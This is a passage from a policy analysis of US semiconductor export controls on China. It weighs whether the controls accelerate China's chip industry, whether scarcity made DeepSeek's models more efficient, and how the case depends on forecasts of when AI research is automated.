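Chips also differ in how easily a laboratory can combine them. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled compute is about as large as xAI's total supply, but many sellers trade only a few hundred chips at a time, and Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how much of this hardware can work together in large training runs. Scattered chips are still useful for small experiments and for running automated researchers, which do not all have to be in one place. A rented cluster in Johor may be newer and better maintained, but the laboratory can lose access to it if a licence is refused.

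Chinese developers can also choose whether a chip shortage affects their research or their customers more. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects them to respond to the November rule by training models in China and serving more customers from abroad. A laboratory could keep its experiments going by giving its best domestic chips to research, but its customers would wait longer for answers and it would earn less money to buy more chips.

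## Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent American chips has to turn to Chinese suppliers. Critics of the controls argue that the company's money and its engineers' help will give China a chip industry it would otherwise have built much later, or never. If they are right, premise 6 becomes doubtful, and in time so does premise 1, because the controls would shrink the compute gap they are meant to protect.

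### The objection

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that forcing Nvidia out of China was a mistake that "accelerated their chip industry" and made Chinese AI developers concentrate on Chinese chips. By then Nvidia had lost a very large share of the Chinese market, Huawei had just had a record year, and a number of Chinese chip companies had gone public. Huang has a commercial interest in this view, but analysts outside Nvidia share it.

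The argument that the controls speed up China's chip industry starts from the fact that Chinese chips and chipmaking machines are mostly worse than foreign ones. Given the choice, Chinese companies would usually buy foreign, so Chinese suppliers would earn little and learn slowly. A new chipmaking machine has faults that show up only in a working factory, and the factory loses output while engineers fix them. A manager who can order a proven machine from abroad has little reason to accept that loss. Once the US blocks the order, the factory needs the Chinese machine to work, so its engineers help the supplier improve it. An AI laboratory that has to run its models on Huawei's chips has a similar reason to help Huawei.

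Paul Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that every restricted Chinese factory becomes a "technology incubator" for domestic toolmakers. He also thinks the US has lost track of what Chinese factories can do, because the controls forced American companies to withdraw their staff. In *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), he writes that the 2022 rules added "rocket fuel" to the toolmakers' efforts. He predicts that by 2028 new Chinese factories will be able to run with half their machines made in China, even without government support.

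Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that companies will find a way round any single point of control. Its example is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone released in 2023 despite US restrictions.

### Chipmaking machines

The usual reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the aim back to a 2006 government plan. A 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the country's manufacturing plan, called for Chinese toolmakers to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 14- to 20-nanometre chips before 2025. It also called for China to make its own immersion lithography machines before 2025 and extreme ultraviolet ones before 2030. The state put money behind these goals, including $1.3 billion for the toolmaker Naura in 2021.

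But setting a target doesn't make factories buy Chinese machines. According to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge*, China's state chip fund put about $150 billion into the industry, but only about $4 billion (2.7 percent) went directly to toolmakers. Most went to chip manufacturers, which kept importing most of their machines. Triolo therefore has a point when he disputes the claim that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively. The government wanted self-reliance before the controls, but its factories had good commercial reasons to ignore that goal.

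They have since bought more of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. CSIS calculated that Chinese firms supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, by value, and cites another estimate of 15 percent. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, gives CSIS figures of 25 percent for 2024 and 35 percent for 2025. The share is about 40 percent for etching and thin-film deposition equipment. In December 2025 Beijing began requiring companies that want approval for new factory capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The rule came too late to explain the rise to 35 percent, but it will make the effect of US controls much harder to isolate.

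CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent and unified push for self-reliance. *The True Impact*, also from CSIS, is more sceptical. It found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the US tightened its controls, and somewhat more slowly in the last two years covered. The figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts and may be the most important new entrants.

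CSIS suggests that the first US threats did the most to encourage self-reliance and that later restrictions did more to hinder it, which fits most of this evidence. In April 2018 the US cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and frightened the rest of the industry. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American equipment in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time at the company and its suppliers, although no significant US controls yet applied to it. At the time, Chinese toolmakers could still buy American parts and advice. By 2022 they and their customers were already highly motivated, so on this account the new controls added little incentive but took away much of the foreign help.

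The effect also depends on the type of machine. Chinese companies have quickly replaced foreign etching and deposition tools, so controls on those tools may mostly have given Chinese toolmakers customers. But no Chinese company has yet delivered a commercial immersion lithography machine, despite the need for one and the 2015 roadmap's target of having one before 2025. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that access to advanced machines is the fundamental limit on Chinese AI chips, and that fully enforcing controls on those machines matters more than anything else. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) made the case to Congress for stronger machine controls.

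Controls that cover only some suppliers can bring the disadvantages without much of the benefit. China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, according to the Internet Governance Project, while the American share fell from 23 to 9 percent over ten years and imports from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore grew. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers still increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, probably because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before further restrictions. Those sales may not last, but the machines already sold will keep making chips for years.

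Triolo would drop the controls on memory-making equipment. Memory factories don't need the most advanced lithography, so Chinese toolmakers can gain experience there and later adapt their machines for logic chips. That may well be happening, but the supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits Huawei's output at present, and American machines would help Chinese factories make more of it. Lifting these controls might slow the toolmakers but speed up AI chip production, which would be worse for anyone worried about the next few years.

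### Finished chips

Controls on finished chips could help Huawei by sending it Nvidia's customers, but Huawei currently can't make enough chips for the customers it has. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. When buyers are this short of chips, an extra Nvidia sale takes little business from Huawei. It might force Huawei to lower its prices, leaving it less money for future chips, but it wouldn't reduce how many chips Huawei can make now.

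The objection also assumes that Chinese companies would buy American chips freely if Washington let them, but Beijing has not allowed that. After the US permitted H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" was poorly received, and Triolo thinks officials probably told companies not to buy the chip. H200 sales also stalled. In the first months of 2026, this was partly because Washington required buyers to reveal information about customers that Beijing was unlikely to let them share. By May the US had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but Beijing was still reluctant to allow the purchases.

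In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies had to state how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) adds that they had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. It quotes analysts describing the policy as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for running finished models.

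Deliveries began in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Based on ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to Chinese firms, those chips would increase it by about a fifth.

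The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the third quarter. At last year's server price of roughly $37,000 a chip, that would buy about 65,000 chips. Either the stock built up mostly in other quarters, or Nvidia and its distributors still own much of it, or the Hong Kong figure is too high. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China and removed them from its sales forecast.

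Beijing's conduct is good evidence against the idea that selling chips to China would stop it from building its own. Beijing kept American chips out while Chinese companies were paying three times the old price for them, so it evidently values a protected market for Huawei more than a quick increase in compute. Rhodium Group calls this a form of self-denial. Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing behaves this way because Washington has already cut off Chinese firms several times. This is plausible and fits what YMTC did in 2019. If so, however, relaxing the controls now would not restore the old relationship, because Chinese officials would expect the next president to tighten them again.

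Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne cites an earlier report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. If those cards arrive, Nvidia will still have a large business in China alongside Huawei.

The controls on finished chips have probably helped Huawei most by improving its software. Programmers find faults in a chip's software by using the chip, and they use it more when they can't get a better one. DeepSeek's trouble with training on Huawei's chips shows that the software still needed a lot of work, but every laboratory that keeps using the chips makes it easier for the next one. Beijing's import policy also pushes laboratories toward Huawei's chips, so the US controls are only partly responsible for this progress.

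### Rented chips abroad

Chinese firms rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, on ChinaTalk's estimate, or about as much as Huawei makes in a year. If restrictions on remote access cut off this compute, Huawei could not replace it quickly. The firms would have less compute for some years and a stronger reason to place long-term orders with Chinese suppliers.

Renting has also suited Beijing's own policy. If most licensed H200s stay outside the mainland, Chinese laboratories can train on American chips abroad while the home market remains reserved for Chinese ones. A US ban on large rentals takes away that foreign access, but it does less to create a protected market for Chinese chips because Beijing has already created one.

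The November 2026 rule is too recent to have changed what Chinese factories produce. Alibaba said the rule might affect some of its plans for data centres abroad (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Days before the rule came out, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who expected tighter curbs to produce more innovation at home. Chinese state media say this after most new restrictions, and Beijing would benefit if Washington believed it.

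### Dependence as leverage

Some opponents of the controls care less about how fast Huawei grows than about the influence over China that the US loses when China stops needing American chips. Huang told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the US shouldn't give them up. He compared Nvidia's chips and its programming software, CUDA, with x86 and Arm, two processor designs that have lasted for decades because replacing all the software written for them is laborious.

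Patel objected that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without preventing Chinese rivals from taking over. Huang replied, "We are not a car," meaning that a programmer can't change chips in a day the way a driver can change cars. Patel had pointed out earlier that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Huang had said that switching takes a lot of work. It does, but a Chinese laboratory with government backing could do the same work. Selling chips to China creates little dependence if switching is easy. If switching is hard, the US has more to lose from driving Chinese developers to Huawei, but Huawei will also struggle to win customers abroad who already use Nvidia.

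Patel also thought Huang was making two incompatible claims, that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were better and that China would do just as well without Nvidia's chips. Huang answered that people who can't get the better product take the one they can. That removes the contradiction but implies that American chips make Chinese laboratories more productive. Huang accepted this, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the benefit to American industry outweighed the risk, while someone who accepts the compounding-lead argument would think the risk was greater.

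Using leverage also tends to weaken it. The Internet Governance Project argues that the excluded side always tries to become less dependent, drawing on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who call the use of economic ties as leverage "weaponized interdependence". The US responded this way after China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets in April 2025. Washington began spending heavily on alternatives, which Triolo expects to take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the licences gave Beijing bargaining power in that summer's trade talks. Leverage that lasts only a few years can still be valuable if a crisis comes within that time.

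Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic". He accepts that a self-sufficient China would be harder to monitor and more likely to surprise the US, but thinks the controls give the US useful time. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be more than 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, but Rasser doubts this will happen, at least for the most advanced chips.

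Under the compounding-lead argument, US leverage would matter most when AI began to take over AI research. Chips already in China would provide little leverage then, since the US could stop new sales and repairs but could not switch the chips off. If Chinese companies rented chips instead, an American cloud company could close their accounts the same day. Anyone who wants to keep China dependent therefore has a better case for renting chips than for selling them, which is roughly what Rhodium Group describes in its transactional scenario. Renting has a political weakness, because a president who had avoided strict controls for fear of Chinese retaliation would have to cut off China's largest companies at an especially bad time.

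### The compute gap in 2030

Rhodium's ratios of US to Chinese compute, under strict enforcement and on the transactional path, make it possible to put numbers on the self-reliance objection. What happens by 2030 depends on whether the controls themselves change Chinese output:

| Effect of strict controls on Chinese chipmaking | 2030 ratio, strict | 2030 ratio, transactional |
|---|---|---|
| None, and output is weak either way | 17 | 5 |
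| None, and output is strong either way | 5 | 3 |
| They turn weak output into strong | 5 | 5 |

Even in the critics' case, shown in the last row, the two policies only tie, and strict controls would still have produced a larger gap in the years before. If each ratio fell to 5 at its own constant yearly rate, the strict path would go from 12 in 2027 to about 9 in 2028 and 6.7 in 2029, and the transactional path from 7 to 6.3 and 5.6. How much the larger gap in those years matters depends on when AI research becomes automated.

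Nobody knows which row is right, so it helps to treat Chinese success as a matter of probability. Let p be the chance of strong Chinese output on the transactional path, and q the chance under strict controls. Turning the ratios into Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute, the expected figures for 2030 are

transactional: 20 + 13p
strict: 6 + 14q

Suppose strict controls raise the chance of strong Chinese chip output from 40 percent (p) to 70 percent (q), which would be a large effect. China's expected compute would then be about 25 percent of the US total on the transactional path and 16 percent under strict controls. The strict policy loses its whole advantage only if p is 0 and q is 1, meaning China is certain to fail without the controls and certain to succeed with them. Beijing's import policy and the toolmakers' growth before 2022 suggest that p is well above zero, and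 the shortage of lithography machines suggests that q is well below one.

This calculation depends on Rhodium's two levels of Chinese output. If strict controls led to an industry much larger than Rhodium's strong-output case, they could leave the US worse off by 2030. The critics also have a better case after 2030, because the same ratio of 5 can arise in very different situations. On the transactional path with weak Chinese output, much of China's compute is American, and cutting it off would move the ratio towards 17. Under strict controls with strong output, China makes most of its own chips, its factories are still expanding, and the US has few controls left to impose.

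## Whether scarcity makes Chinese AI research more efficient

A chip factory takes years to build, but an AI laboratory can respond to a shortage within weeks by changing its methods to get more out of each chip. Critics argue that the controls have led Chinese laboratories to do this, and therefore erode the advantage they are meant to protect. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the controls a "selection pressure" for efficiency, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes much the same argument.

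Both rely on the example of DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length, in January 2025. V3 scored close to leading US models on many tests, at a reported training cost of under $6 million, and R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several. On 27 January, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock-market history.

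### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell in China until the October 2023 rules. The H800 resembles the H100, but chips in the same server exchange data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), written by DeepSeek employees, describes how the company adapted the model to the chip.

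The largest saving comes from a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's specialist parts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so training takes about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and takes 2,448 billion. DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones. DeepSeek compressed the model's working record of a text to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama, to make the finished model cheaper to run.

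DeepSeek made other choices to cope with slow connections. V3 sends each token to eight experts, which could sit on eight different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, which reduced traffic between them. Its engineers also had the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, because training would otherwise have spent about as long on communication as on calculation.

### What the $5.6 million covered

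The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covers V3's final training but not salaries, earlier research or test runs. It also excludes the extra training that produced R1, although *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* gives the $5.576 million as R1's cost.

Before adopting 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek tested them by training models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens each and comparing them with 16-bit versions. The larger model was similar to V2, DeepSeek's previous model, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. If both versions of it were trained on a trillion tokens, that comparison alone took about 8 percent as many operations as V3's final training. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, or 180 times the headline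 figure.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours to train. Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a quarter to a third as much by the end of 2024. He thought V3 was enough weaker than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost $30 million to $40 million, V3 cost between a seventh and a fifth as much, a slightly smaller saving than the trend implied.

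This conclusion depends on how fast costs were falling. If they halved every eight months, as Egan estimates, they would have fallen by a factor of 5.7, which puts V3 about on trend. The 1.68-fold yearly improvement that Amodei's team published in 2020 implies a factor of only 3.4, which would put V3 well ahead of it, but that figure omits some kinds of saving, and Amodei believes progress has since sped up. If either of the newer estimates is right, V3's low cost needs no special explanation.

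As Amodei expected, DeepSeek has since put its savings into larger models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. By the rough measure of parameters used per token multiplied by training tokens, V4-Pro took about three times as much training compute as V3.

### The models of 2026 and Huawei's chips

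DeepSeek's later models are even more efficient, but the company still describes compute as a limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less computation, and proposes using more computation to fix this. V3.2 also needed more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce answers of the same quality, which offset part of the saving on each token.

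V4-Pro improved on V3.2 mainly in handling long texts. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27 percent as much computation per new token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory for its working record. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the leading models at reasoning.

DeepSeek has also tried to make its models work on Chinese chips. James (2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs handled V4-Pro's post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run. Post-training accounted for only 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours, though reasoning models need much more of it. Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*) adds that Chinese chips run finished models well but still struggle with training.

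DeepSeek's V5 model may be a harder test. DeepSeek plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese press report relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Huawei could start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026. At the end of September, DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027, because it "cannot buy the compute it needs".

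### What an efficiency gain is worth

Anthropic answers the objection by saying that efficiency multiplies compute and does not replace it. Suppose the leader has seven times the follower's chips, and the follower finds methods that make each chip ten times as productive. What this does to the gap depends on how much of the gain the leader can match:

| Follower's efficiency gain | Leader's efficiency gain | Follower's effective compute, as a multiple of the leader's |
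|---|---|---|
| 10 times | none | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 0.36 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 0.14 |

The follower overtakes the leader if the leader learns none of its methods, but falls back to one seventh of the leader's level if the leader copies them all. Even then, both countries have better AI than before. To draw level, the follower needs a sevenfold advantage in efficiency. If methods become four times as efficient each year, its methods would have to be about 17 months ahead of the leader's.

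Scarcity could also help China discover methods faster year after year. Suppose Chinese efficiency grew fourfold a year and American efficiency threefold, neither country copied the other, and the ratio of their chip supplies stayed constant. China would still need almost seven years to catch up.

DeepSeek published the methods behind its best-known efficiency gains, along with its models' weights and much of its software. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes the company as committed to open-sourcing all its models. This may change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, though lab leaders said nobody in government had pressed them to close their models.

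Some methods help the lagging side more even when everyone knows them. For V4, DeepSeek divided the work so finely that chips can keep calculating during almost all of their communication, which lets them manage with slower links. In its tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. A laboratory that depends on Huawei's clusters, where distant chips have to share connections, probably gains more than one with Nvidia's best equipment. A gain of this size would narrow a sevenfold gap, but it is far from enough to close it.

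Anthropic also argues that finding better methods takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) agrees, noting that some innovations require researchers to train large models. DeepSeek's 8-bit trials are an example. Yet Liang told investors that open-ended research mostly needs ideas and very few chips, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unconfirmed translation. Both claims can be right if coming up with ideas takes little compute but testing them at scale takes a lot.

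### Whether scarcity caused the savings

Good evidence that scarcity drives efficiency would be a comparison of similar laboratories with different supplies of chips, or signs that Chinese methods began improving faster after 2022 while American ones did not. V3's cost was roughly on trend, so it shows no such acceleration. At least one of V3's main ideas, the mixture of experts, also predates the controls. The technical report cites work on it from 2017 and 2021.

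The best evidence for the critics comes from DeepSeek's engineers. They used a network design for V3 that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They also attribute several design choices to the H800's slow links. The controls clearly influenced how DeepSeek built V3, but with eight times as many chips it might have built something better. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4, which suggests the limit was a workaround it preferred to do without.

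Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's inventiveness, because he thought leading US companies had only two to three times as many chips. A shortage of money can also make a developer careful. Zhao and colleagues mention the French start-up Mistral as another company trying to build leading models without its rivals' giant clusters, and the controls do not target Mistral.

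*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But AI laboratories may respond differently from chip companies to losing suppliers, and the chip companies may have spent more on research because their old methods no longer worked.

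*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* cites a RAND finding that Chinese models cost a sixth to a tenth as much to operate as comparable US ones, and attributes the difference to hardware constraints. Model size could also explain it, since smaller models are cheaper to run even if their developers have no special skill at saving compute. Liang reportedly said that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters per token, while China's most advanced ones use only tens of billions.

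### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers mostly describe the shortage as a handicap. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes a January 2026 summit in Beijing where the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models and the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot spoke. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Qwen's Justin Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 percent, and that Zhipu's Tang Jie said the gap might be widening. Executives said that US infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger and that this forced Chinese companies to concentrate on current projects. If so, scarcity may be displacing the exploratory research that could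 produce larger efficiency gains.

Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, cites minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting, which the company has not confirmed. According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference between the two countries in talent, models and applications to computing resources. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies with about a twentieth of their compute. In the simple model used earlier, a twentyfold gap gives a lag of 39 months, so the shorter lag would mean DeepSeek's compute was worth five to eight times its apparent amount. Both efficiency and copying, including distillation, would have contributed to that.

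According to the minutes, DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. That is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 that Amodei cited 18 months earlier. If DeepSeek had far fewer chips than he believed, that weakens his argument that the controls did little to drive its innovations.

Besides export controls, lower investment in China contributes to the shortage, according to the minutes. DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion, but Liang said it could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of this on compute. In the translated transcript, he blames part of the gap on a lack of high-quality training data, which he says will take time to collect regardless of money or compute.

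These statements are not neutral, because a founder raising money has reason to say that more compute would close the gap, and a company that wants Nvidia's chips has reason to say it needs them. But one of Liang's remarks in the transcript favours the critics. He thinks DeepSeek may have a lasting cost advantage because American laboratories have never had to economise: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability."

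He also told investors that each new DeepSeek model was meant first to help the company build the next one faster. The compounding-lead argument depends on this feedback, and DeepSeek is trying to start it with far fewer chips than its American rivals have.

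## How the case depends on when AI research is automated

How much a chip shortage holds DeepSeek back depends on when AI takes over AI research and how many chips China can make by then. The controls help the US most while Chinese companies still rely on foreign chips. Their main drawbacks, lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry, build up over many years. People who agree on how the controls work can therefore still disagree about whether to keep them, because they expect automation at different times.

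### Early benefits and late costs

ICLE's brief centers on two scenarios. In one, AI transforms economies and armed forces within two or three years, before China can make enough chips to use it on a large scale. In the other, the transformation takes ten years or more, China has its own chips by then, and the controls have mostly cost American companies revenue. ICLE doesn't choose between them. It quotes Dylan Patel, who expected China to win in the long run because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term". Nathan Lambert added a few years to the predictions of AI company heads and arrived at 2030 or a little later, which falls between the two scenarios.

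Another drawback ICLE describes, unrelated to sales, is that the controls leave China with less to lose from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. While China buys chips from TSMC, such a war would hurt it as well as the US. Losing access to TSMC reduces China's stake in those factories as soon as the controls begin. Having its own advanced factories would reduce that stake further, but only once they catch up.

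In February 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, a defence of Trump's decision to license H200 chip exports to China. Brookings accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, had been close and had required chips that only the US had. Delaying China by a few years would then have given the US a permanent advantage. But Brookings argues that AI progress seemed to have stalled and the leading models had become hard to tell apart, so strict controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

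The evidence since then contradicts the claim that AI progress had hit a wall. METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. Models can be hard to tell apart even when all of them are improving quickly.

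Brookings' conditional argument still holds despite the error, because looser controls could be right if superintelligence is far off. But the compounding-lead argument requires only that AI automate AI research, which could happen well before superintelligence. The military case for the controls doesn't require either automated AI research or superintelligence.

Brookings borrowed its framework from an opponent of the H200 decision. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in January, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sorts the future into eight worlds. The worlds differ in whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. If all three are true, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability".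 They think chip controls become essentially useless if copying is easy because China has good chips of its own, but can still buy time if it is easy because of theft or distillation. They treat a permanent lead as an extreme case and do not assume it. In their view, an early date for automation is therefore not enough to justify tight controls.

According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks take a much more urgent view, believing that full recursive self-improvement is months away and that any delay in tightening the controls risks giving up the American lead. Anthropic's own paper of May 2026 is less exact about timing. Anthropic expected "transformative" AI to arrive by 2028, warned that the chance to secure a lead "will not necessarily remain open for long", and thought people would probably look back on 2026 as America's opportunity to break away.

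### What developers and forecasters expect

Forecasts of automation differ partly because they refer to different degrees of it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but defines it as a system that works under human supervision, which would fall short of full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

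The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change in August.

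The group's November forecast concerns a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

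METR's study of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 percent. They then tried several methods, which gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from the same estimate of acceleration at one company, so they are not independent. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute explains more of the speedup, the dates should move later.

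| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (median) |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | "transformative" AI, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre | by 2028 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic leaders, cited by IFP | cited in August 2026 | full automation of AI research | by 2028 |
| METR, cited by IFP | cited in August 2026 | AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks | by 2032 |
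| OpenAI | September 2026 | automated researcher under human supervision | by March 2028 (target) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (likely) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

METR's date of 2032 comes from a simple model that predates its own study of Anthropic.

Past forecasts give some reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Company leaders were the main group that was too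 optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected to take six months tended to take six to 18.

If the same rule held for longer forecasts, OpenAI would reach its target, set 18 months ahead, in 18 to 54 months, or between March 2028 and March 2031. That three-year range is wide enough to matter for policy.

### Four cases

Rhodium's estimates of the compute gap make it possible to compare early and late automation under tight and loose controls. "Tight" means Rhodium's strict-enforcement scenario, and "loose" means its transactional scenario, in which Chinese companies keep renting American compute.

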